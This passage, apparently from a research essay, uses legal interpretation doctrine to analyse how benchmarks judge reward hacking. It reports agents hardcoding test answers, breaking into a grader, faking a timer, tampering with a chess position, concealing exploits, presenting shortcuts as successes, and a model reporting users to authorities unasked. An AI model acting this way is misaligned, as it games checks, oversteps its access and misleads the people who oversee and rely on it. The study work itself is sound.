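Cole and colleagues counted exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent). Language models read every trial, and people checked each counted case by hand. The researchers left out eleven borderline cases, such as an agent measuring its progress with an edited copy of a checking program or briefly editing a local build script. Including these would raise the share to 1.7 per cent. The researchers also recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately, so the 38 are meant to be clear cases.

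This approach is close to supervaluation in practice, since it gives a definite verdict only on behaviour that hardly anyone would defend. The researchers also released the borderline cases with their trial and step numbers, so a reader who prefers a stricter convention can look them up and recount.

METR had to make similar decisions in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On one programming task, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but none were. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, though it said it was unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is really cheating. Another task restricted which operations the model could use, and models often used forbidden ones that the scoring program failed to catch. METR left this task out of its list of examples because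 it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting the gap or had forgotten the instruction.

### Blame for a faulty test

Some of the hardest cases arise when the test is wrong. Gabor and colleagues found that nine of 154 problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the rules in the problem statement. Some SWE-bench tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote test answers into its program on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. For at least one of the nine, the expected answer is an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent that solves the problem honestly will almost certainly fail.

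One of the nine problems has a test case with an incorrect answer. The human reviewers classed programs written to match it as reward hacking, but many of the model judges did not. The judges were given the problem and the program but not the tests, so they may have treated the wrong output as an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call this a debatable case that they had not anticipated when they wrote the judges' instructions. They also suggest that it might be benign or even desirable for an agent to "fix" an overly strict test so that it accepts every correct answer.

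These cases are awkward because the objective includes both the problem statement and the tests. A programmer who treats the statement as authoritative will say that the agent gamed a bad test. One who treats the tests as authoritative, as people do when they ask an agent to keep going until all tests pass, may say that it did what it was told.

A more dramatic case occurred in an early version of one task, where Fu and colleagues left out information the agent needed to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 broke into the part of the system that graded it and ran its own code there. Fu and colleagues blamed themselves for building the environment poorly. That explains why the agent failed to complete the task, but few people would think it justifies the break-in.

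### What agreement between judges establishes

Agreement between two judges is evidence that they share a convention, but not that the convention is right for the objective. Kripke's Wittgenstein saw the same limit in agreement within a community. In BaitBench, the convention came from the prompt, and both judges received the same definition and evidence, including the scores on the hidden data. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a model family not represented among the agents, agreed with them on 96.4 and 93.5 per cent of runs. But if the researchers had defined any use of permitted data as legitimate, all three judges would probably have agreed just as well on the opposite verdict in many runs.

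The exploit that agents used most often shows that the choice of convention matters. Suppose a dataset contains several readings from each of many devices, and each device appears in both the training data and the public test. An agent can predict a device's test value by averaging its training values. This scores well on the public test but is useless for a new device. In half of the runs, the instructions told agents to get the lowest error and banned direct use of the test answers, but did not mention this shortcut.

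Machine-learning researchers regard the shortcut as a serious mistake because they use test scores to estimate performance on new data. A competitor might read the same goal as permission to use any pattern in the data provided. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier research that documented this kind of leak in winning competition entries. The agents that used the shortcut therefore gamed the task by researchers' conventions, though by some competitors' conventions they may simply have won.

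In the other half of the runs, the researchers stated their convention, telling the agents that an improvement did not count as success if it depended on overlap between the training and test data or on a similar shortcut. If the agents had merely been reading the goal as competitors would, this should have stopped most of them, but the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the change, with its rate falling from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. A different reading of the goal explains little of the reward hacking by most of the other agents. Once the instructions include this rule, using the shortcut no longer fits their text, so an agent that uses it is disobeying them as well as gaming the public score.

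The researchers could reply that nobody needs to find the right convention, because they stated a definition, applied it consistently, and published it with the results. A verdict of reward hacking then means "reward hacking by this definition". This is a good defence of the benchmark, because it makes the verdict relative to a community and lets others check it. The defence doesn't extend to the headline figure, because people who repeat that agents hacked in 57 per cent of runs will seldom repeat the definition.

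### Model judges and ordinary meaning

A definition never covers every case, so a model judge fills in the rest from what it learned in training. Because it learned from the writing of a great many people, it may apply words as the public does, and this might give its verdicts wider authority.

Some American judges and legal scholars have reasoned this way about the law and consulted language models to find out what a text means to an ordinary speaker. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested the idea by comparing models' answers with a dataset of people's answers to similar questions of legal interpretation. The two were at best moderately correlated. The paper concludes that this is not good enough when so much may depend on the answer, and that training on a large amount of text does not by itself prepare a model for this task.

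The study concerns legal wording, and newer models may do better, but it is still evidence against assuming that a model judge's verdicts represent the wider culture. Those verdicts could reflect the text the model learned from, the later training its developer used to shape its behaviour, or the wording of the instructions. If the amount of training text determined the verdicts, we would expect judges trained on similarly vast collections to agree about what is honest, but Opus 5 and Astra differed by more than 50 percentage points.

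The way researchers define the categories can also change the result. Gabor and colleagues asked their judges to distinguish reward hacking from "heuristic" solutions, which work on many of the tests without solving the whole problem. For example, a program might solve small cases properly but return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. The judges' instructions describe some of these shortcuts as potentially legitimate, whereas the paper classes heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour. The GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking, but the figure rises to 25.3 per cent if heuristic solutions count too.

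Even a model that matched the public's judgments perfectly might be the wrong judge for these benchmarks. Most people have no view about whether a device may appear in both training and test data, and if they defer to anyone, they will defer to specialists. METR similarly observed in 2025 that telling whether a high score comes from a clever optimisation or a brittle hack often takes domain knowledge. The researchers who write a judge's instructions would have no such advantage over the public with a word like "comforting".

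A judge model might also favour agents from its own developer. Prasad and colleagues tested both of their judges for this and found no significant effect.

### What models say about their own exploits

One can also ask the agent itself, rather than another model, whether it did what the user wanted. METR tried this in 2025 with OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timer so that it appeared to run almost instantly. The researchers showed o3 its plan and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time.

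On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit did match the user's intention. METR suggests that models might treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, which is how critics of the chess study read its results. METR's own findings count against this reading. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect on one task. The model also tried to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs after the researchers said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

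METR also had people attempt its tasks and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one case of a person exploiting a task the way the models did, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. This is useful evidence about the governing community because it suggests that skilled programmers given similar tasks understood that such exploits were out of bounds, even when they had a financial reason to think otherwise.

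A "no" from the model makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. The flu example lacked such evidence, and the agent there might have misunderstood the manager. The ten answers are not conclusive, because asking whether a plan respects the user's intention may suggest that something is wrong with the plan.

Prasad and colleagues have since studied what agents write about their exploits. Every agent had to end with a short summary of its approach, and agents given the rule against shortcuts also had to report any they suspected. The researchers took the 681 runs that both judges had called reward hacking and used another model to classify the agents' reports. In 113 runs (16.6 per cent), the agent questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 (42.7 per cent), it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In another 225, it raised only general concerns, such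 as whether the solution would work on new data. Among these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method in 34.7 per cent of its own and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1 per cent.

An agent that described a shortcut as a success may have been reading the goal as a competitor would. But the reports also changed with the instructions. The researchers compared pairs of runs, one with a rule against shortcuts and one without, in which the agent used an exploit both times. With the rule, the share of reports that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 per cent, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent. Some of this increase may only reflect the request to report suspected shortcuts. But the rule also prohibited keeping such work as the final approach, and even the agents that questioned their method submitted it.

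Such reports are an uncertain basis for a verdict, because models differ in how much they reveal. METR found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. A benchmark that relied on models' admissions would favour models that hid their exploits over models that disclosed them. Cole and colleagues therefore do not require a model's stated reasoning to count an attempt.

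## How do courts choose between ordinary, technical and trade meaning?

American courts start from the ordinary meaning of a text and depart from it when the evidence shows that its words are used in a technical or trade sense. If the parties to a contract understood a word differently, the court asks which of them had reason to know what the other meant. Judges usually interpret a text that somebody else wrote, after a dispute about it has started, whereas benchmark developers can define their terms before they run a test. The judges' rules amount to a method for choosing which community's usage governs, and we can try applying them to an AI objective.

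### The tomato

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under the Tariff Act of 1883, which put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Four importers named Nix had brought tomatoes to New York from the West Indies, paid the duty under protest and sued the customs collector to get it back.

The importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables", then asked two men who had sold both for 30 years whether the words had any special meaning in trade. The Court took their answers to mean that the words had none, and concluded that they "must receive their ordinary meaning". It ruled against the importers because, although a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, the people who sell and eat tomatoes call them vegetables and usually serve them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert.

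A botanist knows more about tomatoes than a grocer does, much as Putnam's chemist knows more about water than other people do. But this gave the botanist no authority over the tariff's wording, because Congress was taxing food that merchants sell, not classifying plants. Knowing more about the things a word applies to gives an expert authority over its meaning in a text only if the text belongs to the expert's field.

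The justices took "judicial notice" of the ordinary meaning of "tomato", treating it as something a court already knows rather than asking the public, and they used dictionaries only to help their memories. Modern judges rely more heavily on dictionaries, and some also search large collections of text to see how people commonly use a word. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia compared both methods with ordinary people's judgments and found that neither reliably matched them. The methods also diverged sharply from each other, with dictionary definitions tending to support broad readings and data on common usage tending to support narrow ones limited to typical cases. A judge who decides that ordinary speakers fix a word's meaning can therefore still be wrong about what they mean by it.

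The trial judge had been more careful about who the ordinary speakers were. In *Nix v. Hedden* (Circuit Court, S.D.N.Y., 1889), he tied the "popular and received meaning" of "vegetable" to "this particular community". His wording makes even ordinary meaning relative to a community, so a court elsewhere might have found a different meaning.

### The night shift

Eighty years later the same court preferred a specialist meaning to the ordinary one. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires employers to pay men and women equally for jobs that demand equal skill, effort and responsibility and are done under "similar working conditions". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), Corning had paid its male night inspectors a higher base wage than the women who did the same work by day. The company argued that working at night was a different working condition.

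The Court conceded that a layman "might well assume" that the time of day is one of a job's "working conditions", but found that the term has a narrower meaning in "the language of industrial relations". There it covers only surroundings, such as toxic fumes, and physical hazards, so it excludes the time of day. The Act still allowed extra pay for night work under a separate exception for any "factor other than sex", but Corning failed to prove that the difference in base wages was meant to compensate for night work.

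The Court chose the specialists' meaning because Congress had taken the Act's words from industry's job evaluation systems. The first version of the bill required equal pay for work that needed equal skills. Industry witnesses told Congress that this was vague and that most American companies already set wages by formal job evaluation. A witness for Corning described a system that rated each job on skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and Congress put those four terms into the Act. Corning had therefore urged the technical terms on Congress, yet it argued for the layman's reading once the technical one would cost it money. Its own evaluation plans had always rated day and night inspection as equal.

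The legislative history was mixed. A sponsor of the bill had told the House of Representatives that "hours of work, difference in shift" would count as working conditions, while a committee report placed shift differences under the exception. Two courts of appeals had reached opposite results, and three of the eight justices who took part dissented. The majority gave more weight to how the wording was produced than to what individual legislators said about it.

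*Nix* and *Corning* are consistent. The importers could not show that anyone in their trade used "fruit" in a special sense, whereas the government could show where Congress got the term "working conditions". In both cases the evidence was about the text and its field, and most of it existed before anyone knew who would benefit. This limits a judge's freedom to pick a community that suits the result she wants, though a divided court shows that some of that freedom remains.

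### The public or its officials

People who believe that judges should follow a law's public meaning disagree about whose understanding counts. Some favor that of lay readers, who must obey the law, and others that of the officials and lawyers who apply it. The dispute is mostly about the US Constitution, but it applies to ordinary statutes too.

*What Is Original Public Meaning* traces part of the disagreement to the word "public". When American lawyers began to speak of a text's public meaning in the 1980s, they meant what the text expressed, as opposed to what its authors had secretly intended. In that sense, a term that only lawyers understand can still have a public meaning. According to the article, the use of "public" to mean "lay" dates only from 2008.

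The meaning of an AI objective is public in the older sense, which leaves open whether the relevant readers are laymen or specialists. Arguing that an objective must have its everyday meaning because its meaning is public confuses the two senses.

The article argues for legal meaning partly because legal language contains all of ordinary English. A judge who reads a text as lawyers do therefore has more options than one committed to lay meaning. Such a judge can still give most words their everyday meaning, and can use context, structure and purpose to choose when a word has both an ordinary and a legal meaning. One of the article's examples is the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments. "Unusual" is vague in an ordinary dictionary, but the article says lawyers of the time used it to mean contrary to long-settled practice.

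Precision is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the words had the precise meaning. The two sides may also disagree less than they think, since lay people often leave the meaning of legal terms to lawyers. The difference matters most in practice when a lay reader would not notice that a word was technical, as with "working conditions".

### Usage of trade

The question takes a different form for a contract because two particular people are supposed to have agreed to it. The rules come mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code and the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The Code is a model law on commerce that nearly every state has adopted in some version. The *Restatement* is a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the *Restatement*, though it does not bind them.

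Under section 202 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints, courts give words their generally prevailing meaning, but give technical terms their technical meaning when they are used in a transaction within their field. Neither rule applies if the parties showed a different intention. The official comment explains that courts default to the general meaning because Americans use English far more often in a sense the whole country would understand than in one peculiar to a place or group.

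New York's version of the Code's section 1-303, the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines a usage of trade as a practice that people in a place or line of work follow so regularly that the parties can fairly expect it to apply to their deal. This is close to a Lewis convention, except that a court does not assume the convention exists. A party who relies on a trade usage must prove it as a fact and tell the other side beforehand that she will try to do so.

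A trade usage can change what a number means. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contract for horsemeat scraps calls for "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that people in their business treat 49.5 per cent as 50, so a delivery at 49.5 per cent satisfies the contract, although it would seem to fall short to an outsider reading the term literally.

A trade usage applies to people who work in the trade, and to others if they "are or should be aware" of it. Section 222 of the Restatement has much the same test. A newcomer or a customer is therefore bound by a trade's well-known vocabulary even if she never learned it, but not by a private one.

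Trade usage also ranks below more specific evidence. Express terms come first, then the parties' course of performance (how they have behaved under this agreement), then their course of dealing (how they behaved under earlier ones). If a manager has asked an agent for a flu count every month and has accepted counts that included feverish colds without objecting, her conduct is better evidence of what she means by "flu" than a medical dictionary is. Under the comment to section 202, a single occasion doesn't count as a course of performance, and one side's self-serving conduct deserves no weight.

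### "The issue is, what is chicken?"

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), Judge Henry Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract. A Swiss company had bought frozen chicken from a New York seller in two sizes, 1½ to 2 pounds and 2½ to 3 pounds. The larger birds were old and fit only for stewing. The buyer sued, claiming that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. The seller claimed it meant any bird of the species that met the contract's weight and quality requirements. Dictionaries gave both meanings.

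The opinion, which Open Casebook prints in full, goes through the evidence piece by piece.

| Evidence | Side it favoured | Answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", not "Huhn", which covers stewing birds | Buyer | The seller testified that the buyer's contact said "any kind of chickens" and agreed that the cable meant "Huhn" |
| The smaller birds had to be young, so the larger ones did too | Buyer | An order for apples of two sizes can include two kinds of apple |
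| Three trade witnesses said "chicken" excluded stewing birds | Buyer | One of them wrote "broiler" in his own dealings when he wanted young birds, and another had asked the seller which kind it wanted |
| Three other witnesses used "chicken" for every class | Seller | The buyer's witnesses disagreed |
| Agriculture Department rules listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken, and the contract asked for government inspection | Seller | The buyer said that the contract adopted only the grading rules |
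| The price for the larger birds was 33 cents a pound, when young ones cost 35 to 37 | Seller | The buyer pointed out that old ones cost only 30 |
| The buyer let the second shipment go ahead | Seller | The buyer had protested at once and kept demanding young birds |

It also helped the seller that it had only just entered the poultry business. To hold it to a trade usage, the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so notorious and universal that anyone would assume the parties had relied on it. The buyer had no proof that the seller knew, and could not show that the usage was universal because members of the trade contradicted one another in court.

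Friendly thought the seller clearly believed that stewing chickens would satisfy the contract. He added that this belief mattered only because it matched an objective meaning of "chicken". It was consistent with a dictionary definition, the government's rules, some trade usage, the market price and what the buyer's own contact had said. The buyer may just as sincerely have wanted young birds, but Friendly did not need to decide that. As the party suing, the buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not done so.

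The court decided that the buyer had failed to prove that "chicken" excluded stewing chicken, not that the word included it. If the buyer had refused to pay and the seller had sued, the seller might have had to prove the broader sense, and it might also have lost on the same evidence. When a text has two well-supported readings, the burden of proof determines who wins without showing which reading is correct.

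### Whose meaning prevails

Section 201 of the Restatement, titled "Whose Meaning Prevails", covers cases where the parties privately understood a term in different ways. But if both understood it in the same way, that meaning governs, even if any wider community would understand the term differently. For example, two traders who both use "Tuesday" to mean Wednesday have a contract for Wednesday.

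If the parties did not agree, the court considers what each had reason to know, which is roughly what a reasonable person with the same information would have realised. With two parties, A and B, there are four possibilities.

| | B had reason to know A's meaning | B had no reason to know A's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **A had no reason to know B's meaning** | A's meaning governs | Neither governs |
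| **A had reason to know B's meaning** | Neither governs | B's meaning governs |

Actual knowledge counts for more than reason to know. If B knew what A meant, and A did not know that B meant something else, A's meaning governs even if A was careless.

The North Carolina case *Joyner v. Adams* (1987) illustrates the test. A developer had to finish developing land for an office park by a certain date or pay more rent. By then, one lot had roads, water and sewers but no building. The landowner understood the lease to require buildings. The developer relied on the usage of local property dealers, who call a lot "developed" once it is ready for building. The trial court found that the two had never agreed on this point but still awarded the owner $93,695.75. The appeal court sent the case back because the trial court had not established whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the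 other meant. The owner could win only if the developer had reason to know her meaning and she had no reason to know his.

The English case *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) is the standard example of a dispute in which neither party's meaning governs. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*, but two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The cotton came on the December ship, and the buyer refused it, saying he had meant the October one. The court gave judgment for the buyer without explaining why. Lawyers usually take the case to show that there is no contract if each side reasonably meant a different ship and neither had reason to know which ship the other meant.

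In *Raffles*, every competent speaker of English would have agreed on the linguistic meaning of "the *Peerless* from Bombay". The parties belonged to the same linguistic community but still referred to different ships, so naming the right community would not have helped them.

### Doubtful words and their drafter

Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, if a term has several reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that operates against the party who supplied the words. The trial court in *Joyner* used this rule to decide for the landowner because it believed the developer had drafted the lease. The appeal court rejected this use of the rule because both sides knew the property business, had bargained as equals and had gone over the clause closely.

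The appeal court gave three reasons for the rule. A drafter is likely to have looked after her own interests, is more likely to have known that a word was uncertain, and may have left it obscure on purpose. The rule therefore suits standard forms that a customer can't change, such as insurance policies. Open Casebook's *RLLI Section 4* quotes a restatement of insurance law, which further justifies the rule on the ground that it spreads the cost of unavoidable ambiguity over all policyholders instead of leaving it with one.

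*Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law* (Klass, 2018) distinguishes interpretation, which identifies the meaning of words or actions, from construction, which determines their legal effect. When courts prefer the reading that is worse for the drafter, they are engaged in construction, because they are not looking to what the parties intended. Their choice is therefore not evidence of what the words meant.

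Courts also use construction when the parties never thought about the situation that arose. Under section 204, the court then supplies a reasonable term if the contract needs one. The comment says looking for the parties' meaning in such a case is "fruitless", and that the court should rely on the community's standards of fairness rather than imagine what the parties would have agreed. The designer who never thought of a robot flipping the Lego block is in the same position. On this approach, a judge should say that she is supplying a condition, and not claim to have found it in the designer's mind.

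### The chess instruction in court

If we apply these rules to the model that altered the stored position to beat the chess engine, the result would depend partly on whether the instruction came from a casual user or from Palisade's researchers.

Ordinary meaning counts against the model. If a man said he had beaten a grandmaster but had moved the pieces while the grandmaster was out of the room, few people would agree that he had won. Ordinary meaning is less helpful with a model that took its moves from another engine, because ordinary speakers may well disagree about whether that counts as winning.

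Technical meaning applies when a term is used within its field, but the instruction mentions both a chess engine and a command line, so it could belong to chess or to computing. *Corning* suggests looking at how the words came to be in the text. The researchers wrote them for a test of specification gaming, which makes sense only if winning by play differs from winning by tampering, so their origin favours the chess players' reading.

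A defender of the model could argue that, by trade usage, people in security contests take an instruction like this as permission to attack the game itself. The defender would have to prove that they regularly do, and that the usage extends to a task nobody had called a contest. The defender would also have to show that whoever gave the instruction worked in that trade or should have known of the usage. Researchers who test AI systems probably should have known of it. A casual user is new to the trade, like the seller in *Frigaliment*, so the usage would not bind that user.

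*Frigaliment* also gives the defender a better argument. The low price suggested that the buyer could not have been expecting young birds. Likewise, the models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish honestly, which suggests that the researchers could not have been expecting them to. But a seller will not knowingly trade at a loss, while a researcher may deliberately set a task that can't be done honestly to see what the model does.

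If the evidence is still evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. A critic who accuses the model of gaming would have to prove the narrower sense of "win", and a company that wants credit for the win would have to prove the broader sense. Both would fail, and the two results would not contradict each other.

Under section 201, the casual user's meaning governs because she had no reason to know that anyone might take "win" to include altering files, and the model had every reason to know what she meant. The researchers are in a weaker position. They were looking for this behaviour, so they had reason to know of the permissive reading. If the model also had reason to know what they meant, neither meaning governs. The run then resembles the contract in *Raffles*, and there was no agreed objective for the model to meet or game. The researchers' meaning would still govern if they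 could show that the model knew what they meant and that they did not know the model meant something else. o1-preview's note that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly" shows that it had considered the stricter reading, but not that it knew the researchers held it.

If the permissive reading is reasonable, section 206 favours the model in both cases, because the researchers and the casual user each supplied the words. That seems perverse for the casual user. The rule exists mainly to protect people who had no say in the wording from people who did, and she is hardly the stronger party in her dealings with an AI company. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the standing instructions a company writes for its own model, and to resolve doubts about them against the company.

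### A reader with no excuse of ignorance

The seller in *Frigaliment* could argue that it was new to the poultry trade. That argument is seldom available for a large language model, because its training text includes writing by poultry dealers, chess players, physicians and entrants in security competitions. If the presence of a convention in the training text is enough to establish reason to know it, that standard is met for nearly every convention.

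This weakens the excuse that the model followed the user's words literally. In a dispute between a well-read model and a user who knows only her own usage, section 201 will nearly always favour the user. The excuse is even weaker when the model can ask what she meant. When the seller inquired about "chickens", one of the poultry suppliers asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens, and a model that is aware of two readings could ask a similar question.

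But a model that has learned many conventions still has to infer from the circumstances which one applies. It has learned how both tournament players and security contestants use "win", for example, but it has to work out which group it is dealing with, and a person with the same information could get that wrong. Section 201 doesn't help with this inference, because a court that applies it has already heard evidence about what each party meant and needs the rule only to choose between those meanings.

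Reading about a convention may also give a model less reason to know it than it would give a person. The "reason to know" standard assumes a person who would have noticed the problem if she had paid proper attention. A model may have been trained on the relevant text but fail to connect it with the task. It is unclear whether such a model is more like a careless person or an uninformed one, and the contract cases give no guidance.

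### Limits of the analogy

A model is not a party to a contract and owes no damages, and people disagree about whether it attaches a meaning to words at all. Its developer often does have a contract with the user, but nobody at the company read the instruction before the model acted on it, so it makes little sense to ask what the company, instead of the model, understood by "win".

The reason-to-know test is also partly about fairness. Under the comment to section 200, a person is not bound by a meaning she had no reason to know of, because it would be wrong to make her bear the consequences. A model does not need this protection, so the fairness argument applies at most to the people who might be blamed for what the model did.

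Only some of these rules help a judge discover what an objective means. Evidence of ordinary, technical and trade usage helps, as does a history of accepted performance. Burdens of proof and the rule against drafters determine who bears the loss when that evidence doesn't settle the meaning. Section 201 does some of both, because it considers what the parties could have known about each other's meaning and places the loss on the one who should have known better. A judge who used the rule against drafters to clear the chess-playing model would show that the researchers should bear the loss from a vague instruction, but not that altering the position was a way of winning.

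Courts need such rules because they have to decide the case. People who evaluate AI models usually don't have to choose between readings. They can report that an instruction had two reasonable readings, give the result under each, and rewrite the instruction before the next run.

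## Can a specification name the community that governs it?

The simplest way to prevent a dispute about whose conventions govern an objective is to name the community in the objective. Palisade's researchers could have added a line to their chess instruction, such as "Read this as tournament players would." Nobody could then have called the task a security contest to defend a model that altered the stored position. Engineers have written such declarations for decades.

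### Defined keywords

In ordinary English, "should" can express anything from a duty to mild advice. This is a problem for the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose standards different companies follow to build equipment that works together. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) therefore defines a short list of words for the Task Force's documents, called RFCs. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "MAY" marks a truly optional item. "SHOULD" means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but that the reader must first weigh the full implications. An author adopts these definitions by including a standard sentence near the start of the document.

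The sentence settles how binding a requirement is, but not what it requires. If a standard states that a server "MUST reply promptly", readers will agree that a prompt reply is compulsory but may disagree about whether three seconds is prompt. "SHOULD" leaves more to the reader, who also has to decide what counts as a valid reason for not complying.

The definitions also left it unclear whether a lower-case "must" had the defined meaning, because Bradner noted only that the words "are often capitalized". His own memo contains both forms. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that only the capitalised words have the defined meanings.

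### A vocabulary for one project

The RFC keywords serve a whole profession, while *Domain-Driven Design Reference* (Evans, 2015) describes how a single software team can agree on its vocabulary. Evans argues that neither the domain experts' jargon nor the programmers' terms can be the common language, because neither serves every need. The two groups should instead develop a "ubiquitous language" together and use it in conversation, diagrams and code. This creates a third community, so nobody has to choose between engineers and domain experts.

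The language holds only within a "bounded context", typically one subsystem or one team's work. Large organisations need several. According to *Bounded Context*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, different contexts may model something they share, such as a customer, in completely different ways, and human culture is usually the dominant factor in where the boundaries fall.

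Suppose a hospital's software team agrees that "flu" means a positive test for the influenza virus. This settles whether the project counts a feverish cold as flu, but not what a manager outside the team means when she types "flu" into the finished system. Her message could be read in the team's context or in her own office's, just as "biweekly" could be read in the context of the office or the gym. Evans does not expect the vocabulary to remove all confusion even within the team, and he recommends that members resolve what remains by talking, as people do with ordinary words.

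People who work with AI agents have begun to write something similar. They keep lists of rules and preferences for their agents, and *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list an "intent specification". One user's list for a sheepdog game had 27 requirements, including that the sheep "should react realistically to the dog's presence". A shepherd and a gamer might disagree about what is realistic, and the rule doesn't settle whose standard applies.

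A line naming the community could help, but it might change the meaning of many other lines in the specification. Vaithilingam and colleagues built an interface that finds conflicts between a new entry and the existing list, and tried it with 12 people. Half of them preferred to see the conflicts first and resolve them one by one, although the interface also offered to revise the whole list at once. If a user tells an agent to read her list as a shepherd would, she might also want to see which requirements that affects.

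### A measure of disagreement

None of these practices measures how much disagreement a declaration removes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) includes such a measurement. The researchers studied rules of the kind that developers use in Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic in which a model judges responses against written principles and the developers train on its judgments. They argue that legal systems have ways of limiting disagreement about what a rule means, such as precedent and appeals, and that AI training has nothing comparable.

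Their framework starts from a set of reasonable interpreters. An interpreter takes a scenario *s*, a set of rules *C* and a strategy *T* for reading the rules, and returns a judgment, such as "complies" or "does not comply". To count as reasonable, a strategy must rely on the text of the rules, have some legal or practical support, and lead to its judgments by coherent reasoning. If *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who return judgment *y*, their disagreement about the scenario is the entropy

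*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

summed over the possible judgments. With two possible judgments, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. For five judges who split 3 to 2,

*D* = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971.

A 4 to 1 split gives 0.722 whether the majority thinks the response complies or thinks it doesn't, so the measure can show how far the judges are from agreement but not which side is right.

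### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues used five open models as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and drew 5,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Each judge decided whether the AI's response complied with a single rule. To save computation, they tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, then used all 5,000 for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

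For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. One dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so occasional dissent by each judge could produce this result. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, they would fail to agree about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But the judges split much more deeply on the worst rules. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges lacked consensus on it in 94 per cent of scenarios, and the average entropy was 0.81, higher than if they had split 4 to 1 every time.

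The wording of the rules probably accounts for some of this. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two responses, and the researchers turned each into a requirement that a single response could meet or fail. A judge asked which of two soup recipes better supports equality can call it a tie. But a strict judge and a lenient one could reasonably disagree about whether a single soup recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. The 20 rules are therefore good evidence that the adapted rules are ambiguous, but weaker evidence that the originals are.

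Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral conduct, though the company had not explicitly asked it to. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that the model may have been following an ambiguous principle that favours responses "less risky for humanity in the long run".

### Telling the judges how to read

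The researchers then told the judges to use one of twelve interpretive strategies, all adapted from the principles American judges use to interpret laws. The "ordinary meaning" strategy comes closest to naming a governing community. It gives each word its everyday sense unless the context clearly calls for a technical one, which is roughly how the Supreme Court approached the tomato. The "broad" strategy interprets a rule according to what a reasonable designer would have wanted it to achieve. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

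| Rule | No strategy | Ordinary meaning | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

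Telling readers to use ordinary meaning reduced disagreement on all five rules, by 0.06 to 0.16, but most of the disagreement remained. Readers given this instruction may still settle on different ordinary meanings, as Tobia found when he compared dictionaries with data on common usage. No strategy was best for every rule, and the broad strategy slightly increased disagreement about human control.

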